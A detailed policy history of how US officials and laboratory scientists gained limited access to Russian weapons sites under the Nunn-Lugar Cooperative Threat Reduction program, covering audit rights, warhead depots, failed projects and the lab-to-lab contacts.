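# American access to Russian weapons facilities under Cooperative Threat Reduction, and whether aid could open AI facilities

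## The Soviet weapons complex and the American offer of help

Cooperative Threat Reduction is a US Defense Department program, often called the Nunn-Lugar program after the two senators behind its founding law. From 1992 it paid to secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons left by the Soviet Union in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The US Energy Department ran related work on guarding nuclear material. The money went into equipment and construction at specific locations, so American officials, contractors and laboratory scientists traveled there, sometimes inside Russian weapons sites that the Soviet state had kept closed to foreigners. This access had limits from the start. It narrowed in the late 1990s, and cooperation on nuclear material security ended in late 2014, according to HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security. A newer question is whether offering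 help could gain similar access to AI data centers and the companies that develop AI.

### What the Soviet Union left behind

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia took over the world's largest stock of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Christoff, 2003), testimony to a House committee from the General Accounting Office (GAO, Congress's audit office), listed about 30,000 nuclear weapons, 600 metric tons of weapons-usable nuclear material, 40,000 metric tons of declared chemical weapons, and 2,100 missiles and bombers to deliver warheads. About 40 research institutes had worked on biological weapons. Outsiders could estimate only that between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists no longer had full-time work.

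Other counts differ. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the Defense Department's official history of the program, puts the whole Soviet arsenal at roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons and 44,000 tons of chemical weapons. The long-range nuclear weapons are better documented because Moscow provided figures for them while negotiating the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). The two sides exchanged no such figures for shorter-range weapons, and Harahan's estimates for Russia range from 15,000 to 20,000.

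American officials worried more about the uranium and plutonium outside warheads than about the warheads themselves, which are bulky, numbered and mostly under military guard. "Weapons-usable" here means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that can go into a bomb without further enrichment or reprocessing. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a thief would need only 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium to make a bomb, and the Energy Department suspected that less would do. GAO put the Russian stock outside weapons at 603 metric tons, enough for almost 40,000 bombs. A bookkeeping error of one part in ten thousand would be about 60 kilograms, enough for two uranium bombs. The material gives off little radiation, and one or two people can carry it away in a container.

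It was also scattered. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) reports a division of the Russian complex into five sectors, drawn up at Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories:

- weapons themselves, largely in the hands of the Defense Ministry
- the defense plants of Minatom, the Ministry of Atomic Energy, which held parts from dismantled warheads and large stocks of uranium and plutonium
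- Minatom's civilian reactor institutes and fuel factories
- research institutes outside Minatom, most with small quantities, though the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow had several tons
- fuel for submarines and icebreakers

The Energy Department knew of 80 to 100 facilities with such material across the former Soviet Union, and one of its officials thought there might be 35 more.

### Security that depended on watching people

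The Soviet system had guarded all this mainly by controlling the people around it. The weapons complex sat in closed cities, restricted towns built around a weapons facility, with their own fences and guard forces, and cut off from ordinary life outside. The KGB, the Soviet security service, screened the workers and kept them under surveillance. A three-person rule required two staff members and at least one security services officer to be present whenever anyone handled nuclear material. Violations brought severe punishment. The country's borders were closed, and there was no black market where a thief could sell stolen material. Russian officials told GAO that the system had generally worked for these reasons.

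Bookkeeping mattered less, and Soviet plants kept their paper accounts to monitor production rather than to detect theft. Staff measured the finished product against the quota, but recorded a standard rate of loss for material stuck in pipes and equipment instead of measuring it. American laboratory officials suspected that some managers had kept material off the books to cover months when output fell short. When GAO's auditors visited the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering at Obninsk in March 1995, its staff were still counting the 70,000 to 80,000 fuel disks at one reactor, which were pieces of uranium and plutonium small enough to pocket. In Kazakhstan, officials came upon about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Soviet naval reactor program that had shut down years earlier, and the United States flew it out.

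A system of this kind fails when the state behind it weakens. Inflation reduced the value of nuclear workers' salaries, which also came late. Corruption spread, organized crime grew, and the borders opened. An official at one of Minatom's main weapons facilities told GAO that employees had gone months without pay, and that businesspeople and temporary workers about whom the institute knew nothing now came and went in the closed city. The official said that platinum and gold had disappeared there, but no nuclear material had.

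In 1992 someone stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from the Luch Production Association, and police in Russia and Europe seized other lots, some of a few grams and some of kilograms. In 1996 GAO had no direct evidence of a black market in such material. The American case for aid in the mid-1990s therefore rested on weak controls and a handful of small thefts. No loss of a bomb's worth had been confirmed, but material accounting was too poor to rule one out.

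The United States offered its own approach to guarding nuclear material, which relies more on hardware and measurement than the Soviet approach did: strengthened doors, cameras, motion detectors, tamper-evident seals, radiation monitors at the exits, and computerized inventories. American engineers could ship a camera to a closed city without going there, but the Energy Department held that its teams had to see a vault to design its security system and to confirm that the Russians had installed it.

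### The law of 1991

The American offer grew out of events in the late summer and autumn of 1991. In August a coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, failed, and the republics began to pull away from Moscow. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw or eliminate thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied within days, promising to eliminate up to 10,000 such Soviet warheads. These were the deepest cuts of the nuclear age, and they required the Soviet Union to move and store a huge number of warheads while it was breaking up.

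Gorbachev asked the West for help dismantling weapons. In Congress, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin first proposed a combination of emergency food and medicine and technical aid for the weapons work, but the proposal failed in committee. Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican, then offered a narrower amendment to a bill about tanks and artillery in Europe. The Senate passed the amendment 86 to 8.

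The result is Title II of U.S. Congress' *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991), which became law on December 12, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. It contained no new money. The president could move up to $400 million out of the existing defense budget for 1992, provided that none of it came from funds essential to military readiness, such as training. Before any aid flowed, the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to six things:

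- spending substantial resources of its own on destroying weapons
- forgoing military modernization beyond legitimate defense needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed
- keeping the nuclear components of destroyed weapons out of new ones
- "facilitating United States verification of weapons destruction" done with the aid
- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities

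Only the fourth concerns access. It applies to destruction under the program but not to the rest of the Russian complex, and it calls for a commitment without naming any sites or procedures. The law also called for the work to draw on American technology and technicians where feasible, which gave Americans a reason to be on site. Another clause let the president ask for repayment in oil or minerals.

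Congress debated whether the bill was defense or charity. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, a 2012 report for members of Congress, describes both positions. Supporters warned that the Soviet collapse could leave warheads divided among unstable new states, lead to theft or sale as custody broke down, and spread weapons and know-how abroad. Senator Joseph Biden said that the United States would be "assisting ourselves". Opponents saw the bill as foreign aid paid for out of the American military's budget. They also argued that each dollar America spent on scrapping old Soviet missiles would free a Soviet dollar for building new ones.

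The first two conditions in the law answer that argument only weakly, since a president can certify a commitment that the recipient later fails to keep. In practice, the problem was often that Russia did not pay its own share. At Mayak, a plutonium production center in the Urals, Russia was to provide $275 million for a storage site for material from dismantled warheads, and Christoff testified that it never did. Whether American money elsewhere released Russian funds for new weapons is hard to establish because Russia's budgets in those years were so unclear.

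Doubts about the program's value lasted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, called it a Pentagon bureaucracy that spent money on officers' housing and factory conversion while failing at its central purpose of destroying nuclear weapons. Christoff listed 463 missiles, bombers and submarines destroyed with American help by the end of 2002. That answers much of the criticism, but not all of it, because Russia dismantled the warheads themselves at plants where the Americans had no access.

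The two governments had overlapping but different aims. James Baker, the US secretary of state, flew to Moscow in mid-December 1991 and asked Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, for public commitments on command of the nuclear forces, safe storage, safe transport and dismantling, limits on proliferation, and ratification of the arms treaties. Yeltsin wanted Washington to treat Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, and his government wanted help with disarmament costs it could not afford. Harahan describes the program as a response to specific requests from the recipients, and the Russian requests concentrated on surplus missiles, bombers and submarines. Neither government listed entry to secret sites among its requests, but the fourth condition and the practical demands of the work made it part of the program. In their foreword to Harahan's book, Nunn and Lugar recall that the arrangement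 looked unlikely on both sides, because American voters expected a peace dividend and Russia would be opening defense facilities to its main military rival.

The program started slowly because American agencies quarreled over policy and each recipient first had to sign an umbrella agreement, which set the legal status of American staff and the customs rules for the aid. Russia signed in June 1992, and its agreement gave the United States a general right to check how the aid was used. Mistrust and secrecy still delayed the projects. By the end of fiscal year 1995, the Defense Department's program had committed $59 million to protecting nuclear material in all four countries and had spent about $4 million of it.

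### Who worked where

The law made the Defense Department responsible for the whole effort, and at first its budget paid for nearly everything. By fiscal year 1997 the Energy and State Departments had taken over the parts that depended on their expertise. The Energy Department's share was the material protection program, which guarded, controlled and accounted for weapons-usable material. It grew out of a government-to-government program, which ministries and diplomats negotiated from 1993, and a lab-to-lab program, which American and Russian laboratories ran directly with each other from 1994. The lab-to-lab program was the first to bring American scientists into weapons facilities in large numbers. The Energy Department could do this because it owned the national laboratories, among them Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, whose staff had built the American bomb and knew what their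 Russian counterparts would be worried about.

On the Russian side, Minatom ran the nuclear weapons complex and most of the civilian nuclear industry. The Defense Ministry held the finished warheads and the biological facilities that it never opened. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic successor to the KGB, was concerned with protecting state secrets.

| American program | Kind of Russian site | Work |
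|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Threat Reduction (Defense Department) | Missile, bomber and submarine sites | Destroying delivery systems that START required Russia to give up |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | Warhead storage sites of the Defense Ministry | Secure transport; fences and sensors, from 1997 |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | Mayak | A store for material from dismantled warheads |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | Chemical weapons depots | A destruction plant, under negotiation from 1994; security, from 1999 |
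| Cooperative Threat Reduction | Biological institutes with dangerous pathogens | Security, from 1998 |
| Material protection program (Energy Department) | Civilian, naval fuel and weapons laboratory sites | Guarding, control and accounting of weapons-usable material |
| Navy warhead security (Energy Department) | Russian Navy warhead sites | Security systems |
| International Science and Technology Center (State Department, with Defense and foreign partners) | Research institutes, through an office in Moscow | Grants for peaceful research by weapons scientists, from 1994 |

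By early 2003 Congress had authorized more than $6.4 billion for these programs across the former Soviet Union. Of that, the Defense and Energy Departments had committed more than $1.8 billion to security at Russian sites, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003).

### Access by aid and access by treaty

American inspectors also visited Russia under START in these years, and their visits are easily confused with the ones described here. A treaty like START gives each side the same rights to inspect the other. It sets out which places inspectors may enter, how often and with what equipment. The inspectors check whether the other side is complying, and a government that turns them away breaches the treaty.

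Access under Cooperative Threat Reduction and the material protection program depended on American funding. If the United States had paid for the doors and alarms on a vault, it had grounds to ask to see that vault, but neighboring buildings without American equipment stayed closed. Access was mostly one-way, since Russia was not paying for anything at American weapons plants. The two sides agreed on entry project by project, so a ministry with a site too sensitive to show could turn down the help, and the equipment that came with it, without breaking a treaty.

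Access through aid came with weaker rights than an inspector has, but it could extend to places that arms control treaties didn't cover. START dealt with missiles, bombers and launchers, and gave no access to a plutonium storeroom in a research institute. Aid could provide that access if the institute wanted the locks badly enough. An American engineer installing them would also return over months and work alongside the staff, whereas an inspector would go through a checklist and leave.

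Americans had the best access where aid supported work that a treaty already required. Christoff attributed the success of missile and bomber destruction to goals that both countries had already accepted under START, together with "relatively open access" from the Russians. Russia was bound to destroy those weapons anyway and had its own reasons to let Americans watch, so this success is a poor test of whether aid alone can secure access. Warhead depots, Minatom's weapons plants and the military's biological facilities are a better test, because START did not require Russia to let Americans into them. According to Christoff, Russian ministries often refused American requests to enter these sites.

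## The right to check how American aid was used

American officials relied on the umbrella agreement that the two governments had signed in Washington on June 17, 1992, when they asked to enter a Russian site. Its fourteen short articles are reprinted as *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992). ("SSD" stood for "safe, secure dismantlement", an early name for the program.) The agreement gave the Defense Department a general right to check how the aid was used, but what it could see in practice depended on separate agreements for each project and on how it paid for the work.

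### The terms of 1992

Article XIII gave American officials the right to examine, on request, how Russia was using any material, training or services the United States had supplied, "if possible at sites of their location or use". They could also inspect all related records while the agreement was in force and for three years afterwards.

Two conditions weakened this right. The words "if possible" let Russia keep Americans out of a building without denying that they had a right to check. Inspections also had to follow procedures that the two governments had yet to agree on, so until they agreed, the United States had no settled way to use its right.

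The liability terms were much firmer. Russia promised to bring no claims against the United States, its staff or its contractors for damage to Russian state property or for the death or injury of Russian personnel, except in contract disputes. If an American on official duty harmed anyone else, Russia had to handle the claim. US government employees received the legal immunities of an embassy's administrative and technical staff, and their equipment entered the country free of taxes and customs inspections. These terms mattered for access too, because few engineering companies would send people to cut up missiles in a country where they could be taken to court over an accident.

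Russia also agreed not to give the equipment to anyone else without written American consent, and not to use it for other purposes. Either government could leave the agreement with ninety days' notice. Russia's promises about liability, taxes and proper use would then continue indefinitely, but the American right to inspect would end after three years. The agreement ran for seven years, and the two governments extended and amended it in June 1999, according to a later nuclear security agreement in the National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006).

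Separate agreements for each type of project supplied the missing procedures. Article II required these agreements to cover access at the places where Russia used the aid, but again only "if possible". An early agreement on chemical weapons let the United States check how Russia used the aid, but did not make the United States responsible for ensuring that Russia used it properly. That agreement circulated as a document of the Conference on Disarmament, the arms control forum in Geneva.

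*Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001), a GAO review ordered by Congress, reported that an audit team had to give 30 days' notice and could visit a project no more than three times in a calendar year. Nearly all other visits also needed the host government's approval. With a month's notice, a site manager could return a crane borrowed for other work before the auditors arrived. GAO listed the notice period and the approval requirement among its reasons for calling the Defense Department's assurance "reasonable but not absolute".

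### Three ways of checking

The department drew that assurance from audits and examinations, routine visits by its project staff, and intelligence.

In the formal procedure, called an audit and examination, a team visited a site, compared the equipment with an inventory list and read the records of its use. GAO's staff watched one team count about $270,000 worth of office equipment at a business development center in Reutov, near Moscow. By the end of 1996 the Defense Department had completed 28 audits in the four recipient countries, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (1997). The department had also reported three cases of misuse, involving data-processing equipment in Kazakhstan, emergency response gear in Russia, and a crane that Russia had received for dismantling missiles and other delivery vehicles. It believed that the recipients had otherwise used the aid properly.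 GAO found no reason to doubt this but could not confirm it, because it had only 30 days for the 1997 review and did not travel.

Routine visits were far more frequent. Project managers traveled to the sites to watch equipment in use, discuss technical problems and inspect finished work. They made 70 such visits between October 2000 and February 2001, inspecting equipment on 30 of them and inspecting and accepting work on 13. GAO found that officials had not routinely written down what they saw before then, so much of the evidence from the 1990s existed only in people's memories.

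American contractors also visited the sites. One company maintained all the equipment the program had supplied, and it scheduled 361 repair and maintenance visits from May 2000 through April 2001. Host governments refused nine of these visits, all to Russian sites for eliminating missiles, bombers or submarines. A contractor also kept American staff permanently at Sergiev Posad, where the United States and Russia tested fences, gates and sensors for warhead sites.

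Intelligence was the third source. A dedicated center analyzed what the intelligence agencies knew about the aid, and its findings went into a classified annex to the department's annual report to Congress. The center also assessed whether a proposed project might strengthen the recipient's armed forces. For 1996, the department reported that "national technical means", a term for satellites and other remote collection, had detected no diversion of aid.

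### Paying only for accepted work

The contracts provided a further check. When the department bought services from a Russian organization, it used a firm fixed-price contract, which set the price in advance and divided the work into milestones. After the contractor did the work, a US government representative inspected it and accepted or rejected it. The department authorized payment only after acceptance.

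This changed the recipient's incentives. Russia kept a delivered crane whether or not an audit team ever inspected it. But a Russian contractor who had cut up a missile was paid only after an American had seen the result, so the contractor had a reason to help the American get into the site.

The arrangement grew more important as the aid shifted from goods to services. Equipment made up 45 percent of the aid in 1994 but less than 1 percent by 2000. The early shipments were cranes, trucks and cutting tools, which the recipients were to use themselves. By the mid-1990s the recipient governments were telling Washington that they could no longer afford to finish the work and were falling behind schedule. The department began hiring American companies to coordinate the destruction of the weapons.

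The shift from delivering equipment to paying for services brought Americans closer to the destruction of weapons, because they usually saw the work several times before accepting it and paying. Checking on a delivered truck had told them where it was and, from the records, roughly what it had been doing. The shift also made the inventories look redundant. In October 2000 a project manager at an elimination site in Ukraine saw 16 of 33 dump trucks and accounted for the others from records. In December an audit team went to the same site, saw 17 of the 33, and also relied on records for the rest.

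GAO recommended that the department send its audit teams where other checks were weakest, and that the teams examine whether projects were working in addition to whether the equipment was there. The department agreed, and devised ten criteria for ranking projects by risk. Its officials still wanted to keep the existing audits, partly to preserve the right to check how aid was used, which the recipients had accepted in writing.

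When sensitive facilities restricted or refused access to Americans, the department often contracted directly with local companies for services. In Ukraine, it even gave the Defense Ministry a $10.3 million cash grant to remove the last warheads and eliminate SS-19 missiles, because Ukraine's agreement with Russia did not let foreigners watch. American auditors checked the ministry's financial statements for the part of the grant it spent in 1996.

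### A missile project from contract to payment

The project to destroy Russia's SS-24s, intercontinental missiles carried on trains, illustrates how these checks fitted together. GAO auditors visited it for *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005). They went after 2003, when the department had tightened its management, so the paperwork was more thorough than in the 1990s.

Before the United States could fund any such project, the two governments needed an agreement on the type and amount of aid, which they amended to add each year's funding. From 2003 they also drew up joint plans recording what each side had to do. In the plan for one type of Russian missile, the Defense Department agreed to design and build storage for the missiles, and Russia agreed to provide a schedule for delivering them to the elimination facility. If either side did not meet its obligations, the other could halt the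 work.

After the missiles arrived, workers took them apart, including their engines. The department aimed to destroy all the SS-24s by March 2008, and August 2008 was the latest acceptable date. It also assessed whether each elimination met the requirements of the arms control treaty. Using the treaty's requirements greatly helped the person accepting the work, because Washington and Moscow had already agreed on what counted as a destroyed missile.

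During such work, managers visited regularly and held weekly conference calls with the contractors, who sent written reports every month. The department could pay for a milestone once an American representative had accepted it. A manager who expected to miss a target had to warn the senior official in charge of the project, who could stop it. In 2003 the department abandoned a similar project in Ukraine at the development stage because it considered the Ukrainians' preferred method of destroying the missiles too risky.

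Even at these sites, where both countries wanted the same result, Russia began refusing entry to audit teams in 1999, though it usually still admitted project managers. The department regarded the refusals as a violation of Russia's obligations. GAO described the position by April 2001 as follows:

| Where the equipment was | Audit teams | Project managers |
|---|---|---|
| Russian sites for storing and transporting warheads | No entry; photographs, or viewing at another location | No entry |
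| Russian sites for eliminating missiles, bombers and submarines, and for storing material from weapons | No entry since 1999 | Usually admitted |
| Russian chemical weapons sites; elimination sites in Ukraine and Kazakhstan | Usually admitted, with approval | Usually admitted, with approval |

### What the 95 percent counted

GAO's main finding in 2001 was that the Defense Department could reasonably account for at least 95 percent of its aid by value. The rest was mostly equipment in places where Russia restricted or refused access.

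How much equipment the five percent represents depends on the total it is measured against. The department had committed about $2.5 billion, of which only $340 million was for equipment. The rest went to services and other costs, including travel and contractor support. Five percent of $2.5 billion is $125 million, more than a third of the value of the equipment. GAO gave only an upper limit, so the true share may have been lower, but a large part of the equipment could have gone unseen.

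Aid could also be "accounted for" without an American having seen it, because the evidence included documents, photographs, conversations and intelligence. The calculation covered only aid that the United States had given. If Russia refused entry to a building and the project never started, there was no aid to account for, so the refusal did not change the percentage, which could still reach 100.

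The figure also did not measure results, because the audit teams did not check whether a project was achieving its purpose or whether its cost was reasonable. GAO found that the department had not done a final evaluation of any of the 77 projects it had completed by June 2005.

The department planned 23 audits for 2000 and completed 14, including six of the 13 planned in Russia. It canceled or postponed the other nine, mainly because of disagreements with Russia about the procedures. Officials told GAO that the missed audits did not matter because they could account for the projects from routine visits and intelligence. That is plausible for sites that project managers visited often. But a manager who accepts the work also has an interest in the project's success, and a separate team can catch problems that the manager has a reason to overlook.

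Despite the 95 percent figure, the department's accounting report for 1999 gave Congress current and complete data on only a little over two-thirds of the aid, and it arrived almost a year late.

### Warhead storage sites

In the 1990s, Russia accepted American equipment for its warhead depots but refused to let Americans in. The depots belonged to the 12th Main Directorate, the branch of the Defense Ministry that guarded and maintained warheads. The two governments negotiated an agreement that replaced site visits with photographs. An American team traveled to Russia and gave officials cameras, film, instructions for photographing each item, and a unique marker that had to appear in every picture. The officials photographed the equipment at the depots and brought the pictures back to the waiting team, which compared them with the inventory lists.

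In January 2001 the pictures included a "supercontainer" for transporting warheads, with the American marker taped to its side. Another photograph of depot equipment showed a fire truck and a small tractor. The department accepted such photographs as proof that the equipment was at the storage sites. They are good evidence that Russia still had the equipment but weaker evidence of where it was, and they cannot show how it was used for the rest of the year. Russia sometimes brought railcars to another location where Americans could look at them.

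Fencing caused more trouble because it had to be installed. From 1997 the department supplied 123 kilometers of perimeter fencing for sites at 52 locations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Russian Defense Ministry said it would install the fences itself. But by December 2002 it reported having installed only about a third, according to GAO (2003). The United States had also bought and tested alarms and other equipment to stop theft by insiders, but could not install any of it at the depots. In 1999 a senior member of the ministry had said that insiders' knowledge of the security systems was the greatest threat to the warheads.

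Harold Smith, who oversaw the program at the Pentagon during the Clinton administration, explains in *Consolidating Threat Reduction* why Washington could not simply pay for the installation. He writes that the Federal Acquisition Regulations, the general rules for US government purchasing, barred the program from improving storage unless American specialists could enter the sites. The umbrella agreement did not override this rule, since Article XI required each government to award contracts under its own laws. The department could ship a roll of fencing and accept a photograph instead of an inspection, but if it paid a contractor to build a fence, someone had to inspect the fence. As the program relied more on services, it could therefore do less at closed sites.

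The rule was probably only part of the explanation. The department found ways to pay for some work at sensitive facilities without normal access, as in Ukraine. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organization, blamed "joint bureaucratic ineptitude" in Washington and Moscow for leaving the fences unused. The Pentagon said it would gladly help put them up if the law allowed it.

Russian officials also cited Russian law as a reason to refuse access. Smith recalls that when Americans asked officers of the 12th Main Directorate which law kept them out, the answers were obscure. Lawyers at an international firm in Moscow found no specific prohibition, but concluded that Russian laws, decrees and regulations together supported the claim. They also thought Article II of the umbrella agreement gave the Russian president a basis for setting those rules aside. The refusal was therefore at least partly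 a political choice.

Smith offers several motives for it, with fear of American spying near the top. The commander of the directorate had come to trust the program, partly because the United States had decided not to hide sensors in the containers and railcars it supplied, but Smith doubts whether that trust reached the upper levels of the FSB. Some depots also held short-range weapons that the Russian military still planned to use. Site commanders were officers of an elite service that had guarded warheads for half a century, and they would expect visiting Americans to find faults and report them to their superiors.

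The purchasing rule could also help Americans gain access. When Russia agreed in 2002 to admit Americans to a few depots, it opened only the areas where the program was paying for work. According to Smith, the Russians would allow "only what the U.S. regulations demand", so without the rule they might have allowed less.

### Did the aid free money for weapons?

None of these checks could resolve the objection from 1991, which members of Congress repeated for years afterwards, that aid would free Russian money for new weapons. This is because auditors could trace equipment such as a crane, but not how Russia used the money it saved by not having to buy it.

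The objection depends on what Russia would have done without the aid. Smith argues that the Kremlin was unwilling to spend scarce money on guarding warheads that were nearly useless to it. If so, the fences America provided for the warhead depots freed very little Russian money. The objection is strongest for missile destruction, the work Americans could watch most closely, because START obliged Russia to destroy the missiles, at its own expense if necessary. Defenders of the aid could reply that the recipients had said they could not afford the work and were already behind schedule, but a government seeking aid has an incentive to say so.

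Income from selling the scrap from dismantled missiles and submarines was easier to identify. In 2001, Defense Department officials questioned how the recipients would use this income, and Congress later required a report on revenue from the program's activities.

Congress also restricted what the aid could fund. At various times it prohibited spending on housing for soldiers, peacekeeping exercises with Russia, and the destruction of conventional weapons. In January 2003 the US government limited the help it gave to sites that supported deployed warheads, because it feared strengthening Russia's forces. These rules kept American money from some unwelcome uses, but they did not control how Russia spent its own money.

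Supporters answered more broadly that the program made the United States more secure even if it also saved Russia money. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, called it "defense by other means". According to the Congressional Research Service, by 2012 the program had helped eliminate 768 intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles and 155 heavy bombers across the former Soviet Union. Any assessment of the program has to weigh these eliminations against whatever Russia built with the money it saved.

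### Two failed projects

Critics found a more concrete target in two Russian projects that together cost almost $200 million and destroyed nothing.

In 1993 Russia asked for help disposing of heptyl, a liquid fuel, from missiles it was scrapping under arms control agreements. Russian officials said that their storage tanks were full. According to Defense Department officials, the Russians also said that their commercial space program could not use the fuel. The department spent about $95 million over ten years on a disposal plant at Krasnoyarsk. In January 2002, when the plant was almost complete and the Americans were ready to test it, Russian space agency officials revealed that nearly all the heptyl had gone to the commercial space program. The department approved dismantling the unused plant in February 2003.

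The other project was a plant for destroying solid-fuel rocket motors. Residents of Perm, the original location, opposed it on environmental grounds, and in 1998 the project moved to Votkinsk, where residents protested too. American managers continued with the design, expecting the regional government to issue the permits. In July 2002 Russian officials promised the land by September, but in January 2003 they wrote that the regional government had refused. By then the department had spent almost $100 million without starting construction.

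According to GAO, the Defense Department's inspector general blamed poor management in both cases. The office that should have supervised the program's cost and schedule had key vacancies from 1998 until 2003. American officials had assumed that Russia would supply fuel to the fuel plant and obtain land for the motor plant, but the agreements did not require it to do either. The fuel plant agreement also gave Americans no right to enter the storage facilities and measure how much fuel was there.

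The fuel plant also illustrates the limits of the audit right. Article XIII covered what the United States had supplied, so Americans could examine the plant as often as the procedures allowed. The right did not extend to the heptyl, which was Russian and stored in Russian tanks. By the method GAO used in June 2001, the plant would have fallen within the 95 percent, since everyone knew where it was and nobody had misused it.

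Representative Duncan Hunter cited the fuel plant as an example of how the program could waste money. Others replied that it was an unfortunate exception in a program that had spent more than $4 billion. The two failures together cost about 5 percent of that sum, a serious loss but not evidence that the program as a whole failed.

The department responded by relying less on good faith. It began approving projects in phases so that it could stop a project before spending all the money for it, and it put Russia's obligations in writing. Congress also used the defense law for fiscal year 2004 to restrict construction spending until certain permits were obtained and to require on-site managers.

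## How laboratory scientists entered the closed nuclear cities

The Russian Defense Ministry kept Americans out of its warhead depots throughout the 1990s, but Minatom's weapons designers had invited American physicists to their closed cities before the aid law existed. By the end of 1994, the two sides were installing cameras and radiation monitors together. American diplomats had been negotiating for the same kind of work since early 1992 but had secured only one agreement, to protect material that could not be used in a bomb.

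### Acquaintances from before the aid

Russia had two rival laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. The older, at Arzamas-16, was the counterpart of Los Alamos, and the other, at Chelyabinsk-70, of Lawrence Livermore. Neither city appeared on Soviet maps. The laboratories' scientists had published papers on shock waves and high pressure since the late 1950s, and Americans in the same fields read the papers without knowing where the authors worked.

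In *Side-by-Side as Equals*, a 1996 round table of American participants in Los Alamos Science, Max Fowler of Los Alamos described how slowly he got to know his Soviet counterpart, Alexander Pavlovskii. Both men used explosives to compress magnetic fields to very high strengths. Fowler first saw Pavlovskii's name in 1965, on abstracts for a conference that the Soviet authorities did not let Pavlovskii attend. They did not meet until 1982, in Siberia. Around that time, at the US Air Force's request, Los Alamos spent almost $300,000 copying one of Pavlovskii's generators, and Pavlovskii later asked why the Americans hadn't just ordered one from him. In 1989 he sent Fowler a written offer of joint experiments, but Los Alamos had no way to answer it.

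Arms control produced other ties. In 1988 each government measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, to settle how to verify a treaty capping underground tests at 150 kilotons. Viktor Mikhailov, who was running Minatom by 1992, led the Soviet technical team. Over the next two years he and the Americans worked on devices to stop each side's sensors from picking up the other's secrets. In October 1990 he took the American negotiators to Arzamas-16 for a day, making them the first Americans to see it, and told them he expected no visit in return.

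Joe Pilat, another member of the round table, thought Soviet scientists in these years were working within a government agenda, or at its edges, and warned against assuming that they acted independently. Mikhailov's account of the 1990 visit supports Pilat's view. Mikhailov told the Americans that arranging the visit had taken two discussions with Gorbachev's deputy.

### The directors' exchange

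The US government took longer to respond. In December 1990, John Shaner of Los Alamos drafted a plan that would begin with an exchange of laboratory directors. But the National Security Council was busy with the Gulf War, and Los Alamos heard nothing for about nine months.

At a retreat in Virginia on December 16, 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Energy Secretary James Watkins asked his laboratory directors what could keep Soviet weapons scientists from taking their skills abroad. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, suggested asking the people who ran their institutes, and Watkins told him to do it. In February 1992 Vladimir Belugin of Arzamas-16 and Vladimir Nechai of Chelyabinsk-70 visited Los Alamos and Livermore. Later that month Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, flew to both closed cities.

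Hecker found some restrictions easy to remove. On his first morning at Arzamas-16, a guard confined him and a colleague to jogging around a soccer field. Hecker complained to Belugin, and after that they ran through the town. Information about plutonium was harder to get. At Arzamas-16 his hosts told him that they worked with it somewhere else. Chelyabinsk-70 showed him its plutonium laboratory, but nobody there would answer when he asked how they could confirm within a couple of hours that none was missing.

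At Chelyabinsk-70 the four laboratories listed joint projects ranging from basic science to the control of nuclear material and the safety of weapons. Watkins approved the basic science projects almost as soon as he saw the list. He sent the rest to the interagency committees that handled Nunn-Lugar aid, and that decision kept the laboratories from negotiating their own nuclear security projects for two years.

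The Russians said they did not want charity. Pavlovskii told the Americans that his institute wanted collaboration, and that being seen to work with Los Alamos would raise its standing with its own government. When Hecker urged the Russians to join the International Science and Technology Center, Belugin and his deputy chief scientist, Yuri Trutnev, called the center nearly worthless. They were willing to share information on sensitive subjects with the United States, their old adversary, but not with a wider group of countries. They joined later, after the center began paying out substantial sums in 1994.

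### Paying for physics

A group from Los Alamos returned to Arzamas-16 in June 1992. Belugin told its leader, Steve Younger, that Americans talked and delivered nothing, and that this would be their last visit unless something came of it. By the end of the week, the Russians and Americans had agreed on two sets of experiments.

The two laboratories signed their first contracts in October 1992. Los Alamos would pay $100,000 for a test of a large explosive-driven generator at Arzamas-16. It would pay another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's generators, which the Russians would bring to Los Alamos to measure how superconductors behave in very strong magnetic fields. The money came from Los Alamos's research budget because the Energy Department didn't want funds for American weapons going to Russia.

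Los Alamos paid the Russians only when they delivered, so nobody in Washington could complain that an advance had disappeared. It did not track the money after that. In the same years, the Defense Department was sending teams to count cranes and trucks, but Los Alamos was paying for results and could see whether it had received them.

The sums were small for an American laboratory but large for the recipients. In August 1993 Younger came to demand an explanation for a delay in the first experiment. Belugin told him in private that his own staff were not getting regular salaries and could not buy medical supplies for their children. As a consolation for the delay, Younger's hosts showed him the generator, which was in the area where they assembled nuclear devices, behind more fences than he could count. Large technicians stood around the Americans and bumped into anyone who strayed from the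 generator.

The test took place in September. In October eight Russians carried out the second series at Los Alamos, the first joint experiments inside its security fence. The payments for this work were the first money Arzamas-16 had received from the United States, and Hecker thought they were the reason the Russians trusted Younger. In January 1994 Hecker and Belugin signed an umbrella contract for up to $2 million of further work. It settled the legal terms in advance, so each new project needed only a task order, which could be as short as two pages.

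### One fuel line at Elektrostal

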